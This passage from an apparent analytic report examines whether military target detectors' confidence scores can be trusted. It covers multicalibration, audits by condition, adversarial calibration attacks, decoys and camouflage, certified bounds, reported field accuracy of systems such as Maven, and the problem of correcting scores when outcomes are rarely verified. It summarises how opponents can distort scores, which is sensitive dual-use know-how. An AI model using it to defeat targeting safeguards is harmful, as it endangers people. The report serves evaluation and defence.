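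| P(correct | score = v, case in S) − v | ≤ α

The definition allows exceptions for up to a fraction α of each group. Their procedure starts with an existing model and works as follows:

1. Sort the scores into narrow bands and list the groups.
2. For each group and band, compare the score with the share of verified cases that were right.
3. Pick a group and band where the gap exceeds the tolerance, and move the scores of those cases to the share that was right.
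4. Check all the groups again, because the change may have affected others that overlap with it, and repeat until no gap exceeds the tolerance.

Suppose the 1,000 detections at 0.80 also differ by range.

| | Near | Far |
|---|---|---|
| Day | 400 boxes, 90% right | 400 boxes, 80% right |
| Night | 100 boxes, 70% right | 100 boxes, 50% right |

The groups are day, night, near and far, and the tolerance is 0.03. The night boxes have the largest gap between score and accuracy, so their scores move to 0.60. Of the boxes still at 0.80, the near ones are right 90% of the time and move to 0.90, while the far ones are right 80% of the time and stay at 0.80. Among the boxes at 0.60, the near ones move to 0.70 and the far ones to 0.50. All four groups are now calibrated at every score. The four combinations are also calibrated here, but the method guarantees calibration only for the groups on the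 list.

To score new images, the software has to store these corrections and apply them in order. *Who's the (Multi-)Fairest of Them All* (2024) adds this step to the original pseudocode. A near box at night starts at 0.80, moves to 0.60 under the night rule, and then to 0.70 under the near-box rule. If the software applied the near-box rule first, the score would move to 0.90, the night rule would no longer apply, and the crew would see a score 20 points too high.

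The main cost is verified data. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove that a sample of roughly this size is enough, up to a constant:

log(number of groups) / (α^5.5 × γ^1.5)

Here γ is the smallest group's share of all cases. Going from 10 groups to 100 only doubles the required sample, but halving γ multiplies it by 2.8, and halving the tolerance multiplies it by 45. Later methods need less data. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration with an ERM Oracle* (2026) cites a proof that, for a finite list of groups, a sample that grows with about the cube of 1/error is both necessary and sufficient, so halving the error takes about eight times as much data. The method in that proof uses randomised scores, however, so a crew might see the score of an unchanged box vary.

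These formulas leave out constants, so they don't give the number of images a programme needs. *Unified Approach for Weakly Supervised Multicalibration* (2026) uses an income survey of 195,665 people with 10 groups and a health survey of 11,079 people with 14. The infrared drone collection in *Correctness Metric Matters* has 2,898 images. Hullman and colleagues consider multicalibration impractical for classifiers with even a moderately large number of labels because it requires so much data. It is more realistic for a single "hostile vehicle" score than for a list of 40 vehicle types.

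Buyers should also check how a developer reports the result. Some measures of multicalibration multiply each group's gap by its share of the cases, so a gap of 0.30 in a group with 2% of the detections counts as only 0.006. *Unified Approach for Weakly Supervised Multicalibration* therefore also calculates ECE within each group and reports the highest value. In the day and night example, the worst group's ECE is 0.20.

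### What an audit by condition can miss

An auditor can sort detections by fog only if somebody recorded which images had fog. To apply the right correction during operation, the software must also recognise the condition from a clock, a rangefinder or the image itself. Even then, the score for the same vehicle drops from 0.85 to 0.60 when the software switches abruptly from its day correction to its night one.

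Missing labels are a smaller problem than missing images, because an audit can find badly calibrated regions that nobody has named. *Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2026) describes one method. For each case, it subtracts the score from the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong). It then trains a network to place cases with similar differences close together, and averages the differences in each neighbourhood. A negative average indicates overconfidence.

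In tests of 12 language models on four datasets, the calibration error in the worst region was at least 0.06 higher than the overall error for 18 of the 48 pairings, and that region held 41% of the cases on average. Temperature scaling and isotonic regression improved the overall figures but often made well-calibrated regions worse. A correction based on the neighbourhoods reduced the error in bad regions without harming the good ones. The method doesn't explain why a region is bad, so an analyst would have to look at the images to work out what they share, such as wet roads. It also can't find a condition that appears in none of the images.

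Small groups produce false alarms. Suppose an auditor checks 100 groups of 25 boxes, all scored 0.80 and all perfectly calibrated. About seven groups will show a gap of 16 points or more by chance, and correcting them would make good scores wrong. Real groups can be even smaller. The night scenes used by Mahin and colleagues contained 22 trucks, and each of the three YOLO detectors found five of them, or 23%. With so few trucks, the true rate could be from about 10% to 43%. Multicalibration leaves out groups below a minimum size for this reason, so its guarantee doesn't cover the rarest conditions.

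Every group's calibration figure is itself an average over smaller groups. A score corrected for night may still be too low under a full moon and too high without one, and a crew may work through two weeks of moonless nights. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues acknowledge that no small sample can guarantee calibration in every possible subgroup, because that would require almost perfect predictions. Someone therefore has to choose which conditions to audit, and a sensible start is the conditions a crew can't leave, such as its region, season, sensor and shift. Even then, a crew that spends a month in one foggy valley may have only a handful of verified boxes that resemble its own. The most that developers can offer that crew is the figure for the closest audited condition and the number of cases behind it.

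## Tests against an adversary

Unlike fog or snow, an opponent can choose part of what a detector sees. Calibration is an average over cases, so an opponent who changes which cases occur can make a calibrated score wrong without altering the software.

Suppose a test of a "hostile vehicle" detector produces 1,000 boxes scored 0.90, and 900 of them are right. Forty of the 100 wrong boxes contain one kind of civilian trailer, which the detector always scores 0.90. The opponent learns this and parks 500 such trailers where the drones fly. Now only 900 of 1,500 boxes, or 60%, are right, but the display still shows 0.90. If a wrong shot counts as a loss of 9 and a missed target as a loss of 1, a crew that acts on these boxes has an expected loss of 3.6 per box, compared with 0.6 if it holds back.

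An ordinary change in the base rate adds fewer wrong boxes than the opponent's trailers do. In the earlier example, 1% of harmless objects got a score of 0.90, so 500 more of them would add about 5 wrong boxes, while the 500 trailers add 500. Bayes' rule can't correct the score unless the army knows how many trailers the opponent has put out.

An opponent can also copy appearances that get low scores. Suppose 100 boxes score 0.30 and 30 of them contain hostile vehicles, so the score is calibrated. The opponent then makes 70 more of its vehicles look like those 30. Now 100 of the 170 boxes, or 59%, contain hostile vehicles, but a display that hides boxes scored below 0.50 shows none of them.

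### How easily an opponent could find the errors

Work on unaltered images suggests that such errors can be found. In *Harnessing Adversarial Distances to Discover High-Confidence Errors*, a study from the Air Force Research Laboratory and Miami University, Bennette, Maurer and Sisti (2020) set out to help a classifier's owners find its confident mistakes. They trained one classifier to sort cats from dogs, left black cats out of the training data, and corrected its scores by temperature scaling. Its scores for "cat" showed very little overconfidence on the test images.

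From 2,000 images labelled "cat" with scores above 0.65, a search picked 50 for a person to check. It favoured images whose label would change more easily than the score suggested. Errors were four times as common as the scores implied among the first 20 picks, and more than twice as common among all 50. Random picks were wrong about as often as the scores implied. If the first 20 had scored 0.90 on average, about 40% would have been wrong instead of the expected 10%.

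The researchers deliberately created the classifier's weakness. The search also has to run the classifier many times on each image, so an opponent would need a copy or a good substitute. But the opponent would need only one appearance that he could reproduce. Most of the errors in this test were images of dogs with light fur or on a light background, which is a simple pattern to copy. An audit by condition would have caught the weakness only if somebody had thought to list light-coloured dogs as a group.

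### Altered images that change only the score

Most research assumes a stronger opponent, who can alter the image's pixel values, usually by too little for a person to notice. Many of these attacks aim to change the label. *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy* (Galil and El-Yaniv, 2021) describes one that leaves every label unchanged. It lowers the scores of correct labels and raises the scores of wrong ones, so a developer who monitored only accuracy would notice nothing. In one example, the attacked network gave the label "tank" a higher score for a pair of binoculars than for an actual tank.

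The tests measured how well the scores still separated right labels from wrong ones after an adversary changed pixel values by at most 0.5% of the brightness range. The table gives the error rate among the predictions a user would keep above a cut-off, averaged over all possible cut-offs.

| Network under attack | What the attacker had | Error rate, unaltered | Error rate, altered |
|---|---|---|---|
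| EfficientNet | Its labels, and substitute networks of another design | 0.069 | 0.185 |
| EfficientNet | The network itself | 0.069 | 0.553 |
| ResNet, 50 layers | Its labels, and substitutes of the same design | 0.070 | 0.437 |
| ResNet, 50 layers | The network itself | 0.070 | 0.555 |
| Ensemble of five ResNets | Its labels, and substitutes of other designs | 0.064 | 0.182 |
| Ensemble of five ResNets | Its labels, and substitutes of the same design | 0.064 | 0.279 |

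EfficientNet was right on 77.7% of the images both before and after the attack. If all its errors had ranked above all its correct labels, the area under the risk-coverage curve would be about 0.56, so an attacker with access to the network came close to the worst possible result. A user who kept only the 20% of predictions with the highest scores would have found almost all of them wrong. The case for using scores only to rank boxes fails against this attacker, because an analyst who opened the highest-ranked boxes first would mostly open errors.

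An attacker who had to guess EfficientNet's design did about a quarter as much damage as one who had access to the network. Ensembles were harder to attack than single networks, but the attack still more than quadrupled their error rate when the attacker's substitute networks shared the ensemble's design.

The attacker also has to know the correct labels. Galil and El-Yaniv see this requirement as a weakness of their method for large-scale use, but it matters less in war, since an opponent knows which of his vehicles are real and which are decoys.

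Obadinma, Zhu and Guo (2024), in *Calibration Attacks*, measured how much an attacker could raise ECE. Their attacker could submit trial images and see the scores, but didn't know the network's internal workings. On CIFAR-100, a 50-layer ResNet's ECE rose from 0.052 to 0.606 after an average of 73 trials per image. On German traffic signs, it rose from 0.019 to 0.419. Accuracy was unchanged in both cases.

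Attacks that only raised scores did less damage as measured by ECE. On CIFAR-100 they pushed the average score to 0.996, but the network was right 88% of the time, so ECE reached only 0.124. This is still serious for an operator, because nearly all the wrong labels had scores close to 1.

Lowering scores took less effort than raising them. For images that started near 0.90, it took about 9 trials to lower the score by ten points and 37 to raise it by ten. An opponent might want low scores because they can overload a system that sends uncertain cases to people, as Ledda, Scodeller and colleagues (2024) point out in *On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks*. An analyst's queue could grow from 20 images to 200.

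Later work has extended these attacks to networks that classify items by their links to each other (*The Confidence Trap*, 2026) and to language models. *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks* (2025) found that GPT-4's stated confidence had a higher ECE on attacked inputs in most cases.

### Defences and what they cost

Obadinma and colleagues attacked networks that had various defences, using the attack that lowers the scores of right labels and raises those of wrong ones. The table shows some of their results on CIFAR-100.

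| Defence | Accuracy | ECE before attack | ECE after attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88% | 0.052 | 0.606 |
| Temperature scaling | 88% | 0.034 | 0.643 |
| Training on images altered to change the label | 79% | 0.035 | 0.431 |
| Training on images altered to change the score | 84% | 0.048 | 0.504 |
| Raising low scores after the network has run | 88% | 0.051 | 0.218 |
| A network from a public ranking of robust models | 62% | 0.190 | 0.209 |

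Temperature scaling did not help. Raising low scores worked best among the defences that kept accuracy at 88%, but it works only when most labels are right. In fog, it would raise the scores of many wrong labels. The network from the public ranking, which had a different design from the others, hardly changed under attack, but it was already badly calibrated and was wrong on 38% of the images.

Emde, Pinto and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Certification of Uncertainty Calibration under Adversarial Attacks*, found a similar trade-off when they trained networks on altered images. On ImageNet, an attack raised an ordinary ResNet's calibration error from 0.037 to 0.472, but raised the defended version's from 0.090 to 0.135. If the overall error were a weighted average of the errors on altered and unaltered images, the defended network would have the lower error once more than about one image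 in seven was altered. On CIFAR-10, the defended network's error was 0.207 with no attack, worse than the ordinary network's 0.188 under attack.

Researchers disagree about how much adversarial training protects scores. Galil and El-Yaniv concluded that it did not significantly protect them against their attack. Ledda and colleagues argue from theory and from tests on public robust models that it does protect them, because it narrows the range of scores an attacker can reach. They also say it makes the network less confident than it should be. That would explain why an attacker has difficulty changing a defended network's scores, yet the scores are poorly calibrated even without an attack. A temperature below 1 would raise the scores but also magnify any change an attacker made to the logits.

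Another defence is to detect altered images and withhold their confidence scores. Obadinma and colleagues tested three detectors on a scale where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect. On CIFAR-100, one detector scored 100 against an attack that changed labels, 71 against a version that lowered confidence, and 52 against one that raised it. A second scored 99.8, 90 and 78 against the same three attacks. Two of the three detectors still did well on traffic signs when the attacker had access to the network itself. None of these attackers was trying to avoid detection. According to *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026), detectors that look convincing against fixed attacks often fail once the attacker knows about them. A vendor's figure therefore means little unless the testers also attacked the detector.

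Developers of models that answer questions about images could try displaying a different kind of score, such as token-based confidence, the model's rating of its own answer, a reading of its internal state, or a measure of how stable that state is under small disturbances. *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (2026) attacked each score it tested while keeping the answers identical, and no score stayed both informative and robust.

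### Certified bounds

A defence that works against known attacks may fail against a new one. Certification is meant to avoid this by calculating a limit that holds for every alteration up to a given size. Emde and colleagues start from a method that guarantees, for each image, that the label won't change and that the score will stay within a range. They then search those ranges for the combination of scores that gives the highest ECE. The result is approximate because the search may miss the true maximum.

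The table shows their results on CIFAR-10. The size of an alteration is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to pixel values, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. Certified accuracy is the share of images that are labeled correctly and whose label no alteration of that size can change.

| Size of alteration | Certified accuracy | Worst-case ECE, training against label attacks | Worst-case ECE, training against calibration attacks |
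|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 83–86% | 0.109 | 0.100 |
| 0.20 | 74–78% | 0.278 | 0.271 |
| 0.50 | 56–59% | 0.493 | 0.413 |
| 1.00 | 35–38% | 0.564 | 0.471 |

Training against calibration attacks helped for larger alterations, but on ImageNet the gain was only one or two points. Even the better bounds are too weak to support a decision to fire. For an alteration of size 0.20, they allow an average gap of 0.27 between score and accuracy. Spread over a CIFAR image, an alteration of that size changes each value by about 0.4% of the brightness range. The method is also slow because it ran the network on 100,000 noisy copies of each image.

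Fillioux, Christodoulidis and colleagues (2026), in *CalCErt*, propose a cheaper limit that needs no retraining. For each band of scores,

largest gap = gap measured on unaltered images + margin for sample size + sensitivity × size of alteration

The sensitivity is the steepest rate at which the score changes with the image, for any image in the band. Suppose the measured gap is 0.05, the band holds 200 images and the sensitivity is 2. Their formula gives a sampling margin of 0.10, and alterations of size 0.1 add 2 × 0.1 = 0.20, so the limit is 0.05 + 0.10 + 0.20 = 0.35. A box scored 0.90 might then be right only 55% of the time.

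They tested the limit on 11 medical image collections under noise and four kinds of attack. With Vision Transformers and familiar data, it held in 90% to 99% of bands, compared with less than half for two simpler methods. But the limit was typically 0.3 to 0.5 above the actual gap. On three collections where the test images differed from the calibration images, it held less often, and with a ResNet in only 23% to 57% of bands.

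Fillioux and colleagues call this an exploratory first step. The limit isn't a strict guarantee because the sensitivity is an estimate from a single point. The formula also relies on the sampling margin to cover any accuracy lost to the attack, and the margin can't cover that loss if the attack changes many labels.

### From altered pixels to decoys and paint

All of these attacks changed digital images on their way into a network. An opponent who could do that to the feed inside an armoured vehicle would already have broken into its computer, and could do more harm than changing a confidence score. If someone tried to paint brightness changes of half a percent on a vehicle, haze, distance and camera movement would probably make them ineffective.

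Digital attacks are more realistic when the opponent supplies the image. An analyst may rely on a detector's score to judge whether a photograph posted online is AI-generated, and whoever made the photograph controlled every pixel. *The Deployment Gap in AI Media Detection* (2026) altered only a band at the top or bottom of the picture. The share of synthetic images that a detector passed as real rose from 1% to 36%, and its ECE under attack was about 0.25. The scores still ranked synthetic images above real ones 94% of the time, down from 99.7%, so the attack caused many more errors at the fixed cut-off than in the ranking.

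An adversary using paint or netting doesn't need to be subtle. Changing a patch of 4 by 4 pixels from black to white measures 6.9 on the scale used for certified bounds, almost seven times the largest size in the table. The published bounds therefore don't cover even a small painted marking.

*A Unified Evaluation Framework of Physical Adversarial Robustness* (2026) tested attacks meant for the physical world on six detectors, using photographs of single people from public collections. It varied the score below which a detection doesn't count. For every detector, the attacks succeeded more often as that cut-off rose. With YOLO11s, success rose from 67% at a cut-off of 0.1 to 84% at 0.7. With GDINO-Tiny, it rose from 4.5% at 0.1 to 81% at 0.4. This is probably because many people still had a box but with a lower score. A commander who raises the cut-off to reduce false alarms may therefore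 make it easier for an opponent to hide. These success rates don't show how often boxes at a given score were right, and the photographs didn't come from a trial with military cameras at military ranges.

Camouflage that works in this way leaves scores too low, while decoys make them too high. Even a sound detector should give a decoy the same score as a tank if the two look identical at a given range. Suppose 90% of boxes scored 0.90 are hostile, and the opponent then adds one such decoy for every box. The true rate falls to 45%, and no correction based on the image can separate the decoys from the tanks. An army could lower these scores to 0.45, but they would be wrong again as soon as the opponent moved the decoys.

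A second sensor may help, since something that looks like a tank to a thermal camera may not look like one to radar. The results above come from ordinary photographs and medical images and may not carry over to radar. In *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition*, a survey from China's National University of Defense Technology, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025) note that methods developed for ordinary images can't always transfer directly to radar, because targets scatter microwaves differently from light. They want recognition systems to stay stable under altered inputs and electronic jamming, but calibration isn't among their four criteria for a good system, so a radar recogniser could meet all four and still show 0.90 confidence on boxes that are right 60% of the time.

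## Deployed systems: the records, and correcting scores when outcomes are seldom known

In the tests described so far, researchers could compare scores with the truth because they knew what every image showed. An army using a detector in the field can rarely make that comparison. Public information about military systems in use comes mostly from officials and soldiers who gave journalists accuracy figures, and only one of those accounts also includes a confidence figure.

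### The Air Force algorithm

In late 2021 Major General Daniel Simpson, a senior intelligence officer in the US Air Force, described a test of an experimental target recognition program, according to Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*. The program first had to find one surface-to-surface missile in data from a sensor with an oblique view, then several missiles in data from a second sensor that looked almost straight down. Simpson said that the program was right "maybe about 25 percent of the time" but estimated its accuracy at 90%. He blamed the training data, not the algorithm.

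If the 90% was the average score, the gap between score and accuracy was 0.65, and the ECE was at least that large. With losses of 9 for a wrong shot and 1 for a missed target, a crew that fired on such a box would have an expected loss of 6.75, against 0.25 for holding fire. A gap that size is believable, since Dong and colleagues measured an ECE of 0.81 in a 40-layer network trained on handwritten digits and tested on house numbers.

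The whole account rests on Simpson's remarks, though. Air & Space Forces Magazine (2021) credited the story to Defense One, and when Air Force Times repeated it in 2026, it described the 25% as a result "in real conditions" instead of a test result. Simpson didn't say how many cases there were. If the program got 5 of 20 missiles right, its true accuracy could be anywhere from about 10% to 50%, which is still far below 90%. It is also unclear whether 90% was the average of the program's scores, which would make this miscalibration, or a success rate its developers expected from the first sensor, which would make it an accuracy figure applied to conditions where it didn't hold. The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed together, so readers can't tell from the account which change lowered the accuracy.

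### Project Maven

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to find objects in drone video with machine learning. It grew into the Maven Smart System, a targeting platform that all US combatant commands now use. The best-known figures for its accuracy come from a 2024 Bloomberg article by Katrina Manson. According to Air Force Times's account of the article, Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts, and Maven's accuracy fell below 30% in bad weather or poor visibility. Manson's example was snow, but Airwars, which tracks civilian harm from military action, applies the below-30% figure to desert terrain where the weather changes the landscape abruptly.

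Manson has since published a book on the project, and she gave newer details in a 2026 interview with The Wire China.

| Conditions | Reported accuracy | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Overall | about 60% (human analysts 84%) | Air Force Times, from Bloomberg |
| Bad weather or poor visibility | below 30% | Air Force Times, from Bloomberg |
| Philippines, after training on desert scenes | 30% or lower | The Wire China |
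| Ukraine, before retraining | 10% to 30% | The Wire China |

In the Philippines the objects were different and the background was mostly green. In Ukraine the algorithms couldn't recognise tanks, or anything in the snow, until the vendors retrained them on new satellite images of Russian armour. Manson says this took time, a delay that matters most in the opening days of a war. The Pentagon has collected a great deal of imagery of Chinese ships since 2023, but accuracy is still "not where anyone would want it to be". Spray on a vessel's only camera can interrupt tracking.

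These press figures don't measure calibration. None of the accounts gives Maven's confidence scores, so it isn't known whether the scores averaged nearer 0.60 or 0.90, or whether they fell with its accuracy in the snow.

It is also unclear what "accuracy" measured. Suppose a detector finds 60 of 100 tanks and also draws 15 boxes around other things. It has found 60% of the tanks, but 80% of its boxes are right, and a confidence score should match the 80%. Manson refers to "detection scores" that fell to between 10% and 30% in Ukraine, which could be either kind of percentage. She also says the Maven team struggled to test its algorithms partly because it had no baseline for human performance, so the 84% may come from one group of analysts on one set of images.

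Other field accounts measure different things. Ihor Matviyuk, who runs a Ukrainian drone company, told Air Force Times that automatic targeting captures less than half of the targets because the rest are camouflaged. That measures how many targets are found. CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* reports that autonomous navigation raised the success rate of drone engagements from 10–20% to 70–80%, but that rate doesn't show whether targets were correctly identified, since a drone can also hit a decoy. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment*, write that Israel's use of Lavender, which proposes targets in Gaza, appears to have reflected the confidence levels that commanders accepted. In that case the scores did affect who was attacked, but Israel has not published how often Lavender was right at each confidence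 level. Lafontaine (2025), in *C5ISR Center research connects aided target recognition with small UAS*, reports that the US Army's target recognition for small drones had not reached units by August 2025, so it had no operational record.

### Hospital risk scores

The closest well-documented civilian parallel comes from hospitals, which learn what happened to nearly every patient, whatever the score. Epic, a large American hospital software company, sells a model that scores patients' risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it, although little independent evidence about it was public. In 2021 Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and colleagues at the University of Michigan compared its scores with the outcomes of 38,455 hospital stays, of which 2,552 involved sepsis.

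Epic had reported that the model ranked a patient with sepsis above one without it 76% to 83% of the time. The Michigan researchers found that it did so 63% of the time; guessing would give 50%. At the alert level they examined, the model flagged 18% of all stays but missed two thirds of the sepsis cases, and only 12% of the flagged patients had sepsis. They judged both its discrimination and its calibration poor. Recalibration can't fix such weak ranking, for the same reason it can't help the constant detector in the first section.

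EuroSCORE, which estimates the risk of dying after heart surgery, by contrast needed only refitting. Surgeons built it on European patients from 1995. When Samer Nashef and colleagues applied it in 2012 to more than 22,000 newer patients, the version based on logistic regression predicted that 7.6% would die, but only 3.9% did, because surgery had improved. They refitted the score, and on patients set aside for testing, the new version predicted a death rate of 3.95%, close to the actual 4.18%. Refitting was straightforward because every hospital knew which patients had died.

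### Why armies seldom learn the outcome

Few people inspect a target after a strike in enemy territory. A burnt hull seen from above may have been a tank, a decoy or a tank that somebody else had already destroyed. Manson says that Maven's algorithms couldn't assess battle damage because they couldn't distinguish a tank with its turret blown off from an intact one.

Assessments that do come are late, and few people make them. Air Force Times, citing Politico, reports that in early 2026 the Pentagon cut the team that assesses civilian casualties for US Central Command from ten people to one. Meanwhile the number of targets is growing. GZERO Media (2026), drawing on Manson, puts Maven's capacity at about 1,000 targets a day before developers added language models and 5,000 afterwards, and says the ability to cross-check targets is eroding.

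Labels can also be wrong. The Maven team first asked service members to volunteer as labellers, and they were inconsistent. Some scrawled expletives across the imagery. Suppose a box scored 0.90 is right 90% of the time, but the people who verify such boxes are mistaken in one case out of 20. The record will show

0.90 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.05 = 0.86

so a perfectly calibrated score will look 4 points too high. An independent source matters too. US forces struck an elementary school in Minab, Iran, on the first day of the 2026 war. Sources who spoke to CNN about preliminary findings said that the coordinates rested on outdated intelligence. If a developer checks a "military building" label against the same outdated file, it will be marked as right.

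### The selective labels problem

Verified cases are not typical of the rest, because an army mostly learns the outcomes of detections it acted on, and it acted on those that looked most convincing.

Suppose the display shows 200 boxes, each scored 0.90. Crews look at the images, act on 100 of the boxes and leave the other 100 alone.

| Boxes scored 0.90 | Number | Hostile | Share hostile | Does the army find out? |
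|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acted on | 100 | 95 | 95% | yes |
| Left alone | 100 | 65 | 65% | no |
| All | 200 | 160 | 80% | no |

A score of 0.90 is 10 points too high, because only 80% of the boxes given that score are hostile. But it looks 5 points too low, because 95% of those in the army's record are hostile. A developer who raises the score to 0.95 to match the record makes the error worse. If crews then rely more on the score and less on their own eyes, they will act on more of the boxes that the record doesn't cover.

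The bias also runs the other way if investigators open a file only when somebody complains about a strike, because the verified cases will then contain far too many errors. Boxes that the software hides because they score below a cut-off never enter the record, so nobody learns how many of them held a tank.

Himabindu Lakkaraju, Jon Kleinberg and colleagues named this the selective labels problem in 2017. Their main example was bail, where a court finds out whether a defendant offends before trial only if the judge released him. The verified share equals the true share only if, among cases with the same score, the decision to act is unrelated to the outcome. A crew that uses its judgement well violates that condition, because it acts more often on the boxes that are hostile.

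Without the condition, the data gives only a range for the share of boxes that are hostile. Of the 200 boxes, 95 are known to be hostile, 5 are known not to be, and 100 are unknown, so the true share is between 47.5% (95/200) and 97.5% (195/200). Collecting more cases of the same kind doesn't narrow that range.

Lakkaraju and colleagues propose using judges who differ in leniency. If defendants reach judges more or less at random, the most lenient judge's record covers the widest range of defendants and so is least distorted by selection. An army could do something similar with analysts who send different shares of boxes for a second look, if their boxes come from the same stream.

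### How many verified cases it takes

Even with an unbiased sample, the numbers are large. The number of cases needed to estimate a true rate p to within a margin m, at 95% confidence, is about

n = p × (1 − p) × (1.96 / m)²

For a rate near 0.90 and a margin of 5 points, this gives 0.09 × 1,537, or about 138 verified cases. That covers one band of scores in one condition, so checking five bands in each of ten conditions takes 50 × 138, or about 6,900.

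The figure of 6,900 is optimistic because it treats every band as if its true rate were 0.90. Rates nearer 0.50 require more cases, with 369 needed at 0.60 and 384 at 0.50. If the five bands have true rates of 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, the total is about 14,600. An army that verified a random 1% of 5,000 targets a day would need about 20 weeks to collect even 6,900 cases, and longer in practice because the cases wouldn't fall evenly across the bands and conditions.

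Retraining changes the scores, so the count of verified outcomes has to start again with each new version of the software. CSIS says that recognition models need continuous updates from the field as opponents change their methods of evasion. An army can reduce this problem by keeping the verified images as well as the scores, then running each new version on the images it wasn't trained on.

### Weighting old cases to resemble new ones

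Several methods try to correct scores with little or no verified data from the new conditions. Importance weighting reuses the old data, and works as follows:

1. Collect unlabelled images from the new conditions.
2. Train a second classifier to tell the old images from the new ones.
3. Use its output to estimate, for each old image, how much more common that kind of image is in the new conditions. This ratio is the image's weight.
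4. Fit the correction, such as a temperature, on the old labelled images, counting each one according to its weight.

In the earlier audit, 800 day boxes scored 0.80 were right 85% of the time, and 200 night boxes with the same score were right 60% of the time. If a unit now works half its hours at night, each day box gets a weight of 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 and each night box a weight of 0.5/0.2 = 2.5. The weighted share that is right is (680 × 0.625 + 120 × 2.5) / 1,000 = 72.5%, which matches the figure worked out earlier for an even split of day and night and requires no newly verified cases.

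The method assumes that images that look the same have the same chance of each label in both places, an assumption that decoys break. The method also needs the old data to contain the new conditions. If 5 of the 1,000 old boxes were in snow and the unit moves to a place where every box is in snow, each of the five gets a weight of 200 and the corrected score depends on those five boxes alone. One more error among them would move it by 20 points. If none of the old boxes were in snow, the weight is infinite. Dong and colleagues give this instability as the main criticism of importance weighting.

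Their tests on digits include three methods that need no labels from the new collection. TransCal uses importance weighting. DRL is designed to handle unfavourable shifts without relying on one estimate of the weights. PseudoCal blends images into artificial examples that stand in for the new collection. The table gives the ECE of the 40-layer network.

| New digits | No correction | TransCal | DRL | PseudoCal | Labels from the new collection |
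|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten (MNIST) | 0.234 | 0.198 | 0.148 | 0.097 | 0.014 |
| Handwritten (USPS) | 0.157 | 0.121 | 0.079 | 0.053 | 0.025 |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 0.808 | 0.729 | 0.420 | 0.647 | 0.009 |

TransCal removed between a tenth and a quarter of the error, but with a smaller network it made the house-number result slightly worse, at 0.637 against 0.619. PseudoCal did best on the two mild shifts and DRL on the severe one. Without labels, the people running a programme wouldn't know which kind of shift they faced, so they couldn't choose between PseudoCal and DRL.

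### Re-estimating the base rate

A second method assumes that hostile vehicles and other objects each look as they did in testing and that only the mix has changed. In the earlier example, the detector gave a score of 0.90 to 9% of hostile objects and 1% of others. The army can count how many objects get that score in the field without knowing what any of them are. Suppose 28 of 2,000 do, which is 1.4%. If π is the share of hostile objects, then

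9% × π + 1% × (1 − π) = 1.4%

which gives π = 5%. The base-rate formula then turns the displayed 0.90 into 0.32.

The estimate is noisy because 28 is a small count. Chance could make it anything from about 18 to 38, so π could be anywhere from zero to 11%, and the corrected score from zero to 0.53. With 20,000 objects, the range for the corrected score narrows to between 0.21 and 0.41. Using every band of scores also helps, and Marco Saerens and colleagues published a procedure for doing so in 2002. It adjusts all the scores for a guessed base rate, takes the average adjusted score as the next guess, and repeats until the guess stops changing. In 2020 Amr Alexandari and colleagues found that this procedure matched or beat newer ones on several image collections, as long as the scores were calibrated first.

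If the appearance of objects has changed too, correcting the scores can be worse than leaving them alone. Suppose the opponent deploys decoys, and the share of non-hostile objects that score 0.90 rises from 1% to 5%. Now 104 objects score 0.90, and 9 of them are hostile, a true rate of about 0.09. The software cannot recognise the decoys, so it estimates that 52.5% of all objects are hostile and displays a "corrected" score of 0.91 for these 104.

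Importance weighting assumes that the meaning of an image stays the same, and base-rate estimation assumes that the appearance of each category stays the same. When an army moves from a desert to a snowy front line, both usually change, and it cannot work out how much of the difference comes from each using unlabelled footage alone, however much it collects.

### Predicting accuracy without labels

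A more modest aim is to predict the detector's accuracy in the new conditions. The crudest way is to average its scores. In the earlier fog example, the average score fell from 0.80 to 0.76 while accuracy fell from 80% to 60%, so the prediction would have been 16 points too high.

Saurabh Garg and colleagues proposed a better rule in 2022. If a detector is right on 800 of 1,000 held-out cases, the rule sets a cut-off that 800 of the 1,000 scores exceed, say 0.62. If 650 of 1,000 scores exceed 0.62 in the new conditions, the predicted accuracy is 65%. Across many image collections and kinds of shift, the researchers found this two to four times as accurate as earlier methods. They also proved that no method of this kind can work in general without some assumption about the shift.

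The rule predicts a target detector's accuracy from its scores, so it can't detect a failure that leaves the scores high. The satellite-trained encoders failed this way under simulated cloud, and so did Simpson's program, if his account is right. A predicted accuracy of 65% is a good reason to investigate a detector, but a prediction of 90% is only weak evidence that nothing is wrong. Either figure is an overall accuracy and doesn't show how often boxes scored 0.90 are right.

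### Pooling units

A crew with ten verified boxes can borrow information from other crews. Suppose that across a brigade, boxes scored 0.90 are right 80% of the time, and that the true rates of individual crews typically differ from this by about 9 points. A Bayesian calculation can express that knowledge as 20 imaginary cases, 16 of them right, and add each crew's own cases to them. For a crew with 5 right out of 10,

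(16 + 5) / (20 + 10) = 0.70

The crew's record alone gives an estimate of 0.50, with a margin of about 30 points either way, and pooling narrows that margin to about 16 points. As the crew verifies more boxes, its own record comes to outweigh the imaginary cases.

In a classic demonstration from the 1970s, Bradley Efron and Carl Morris estimated the season's batting averages of 18 baseball players from their first 45 times at bat. Pulling each player's figure towards the group's average cut the total squared error from 0.077 to 0.022. In 2020, Disi Ji, Padhraic Smyth and Mark Steyvers applied the idea to calibration, combining a few labelled cases per group with many unlabelled ones. They reported consistently smaller errors in estimates for small groups.

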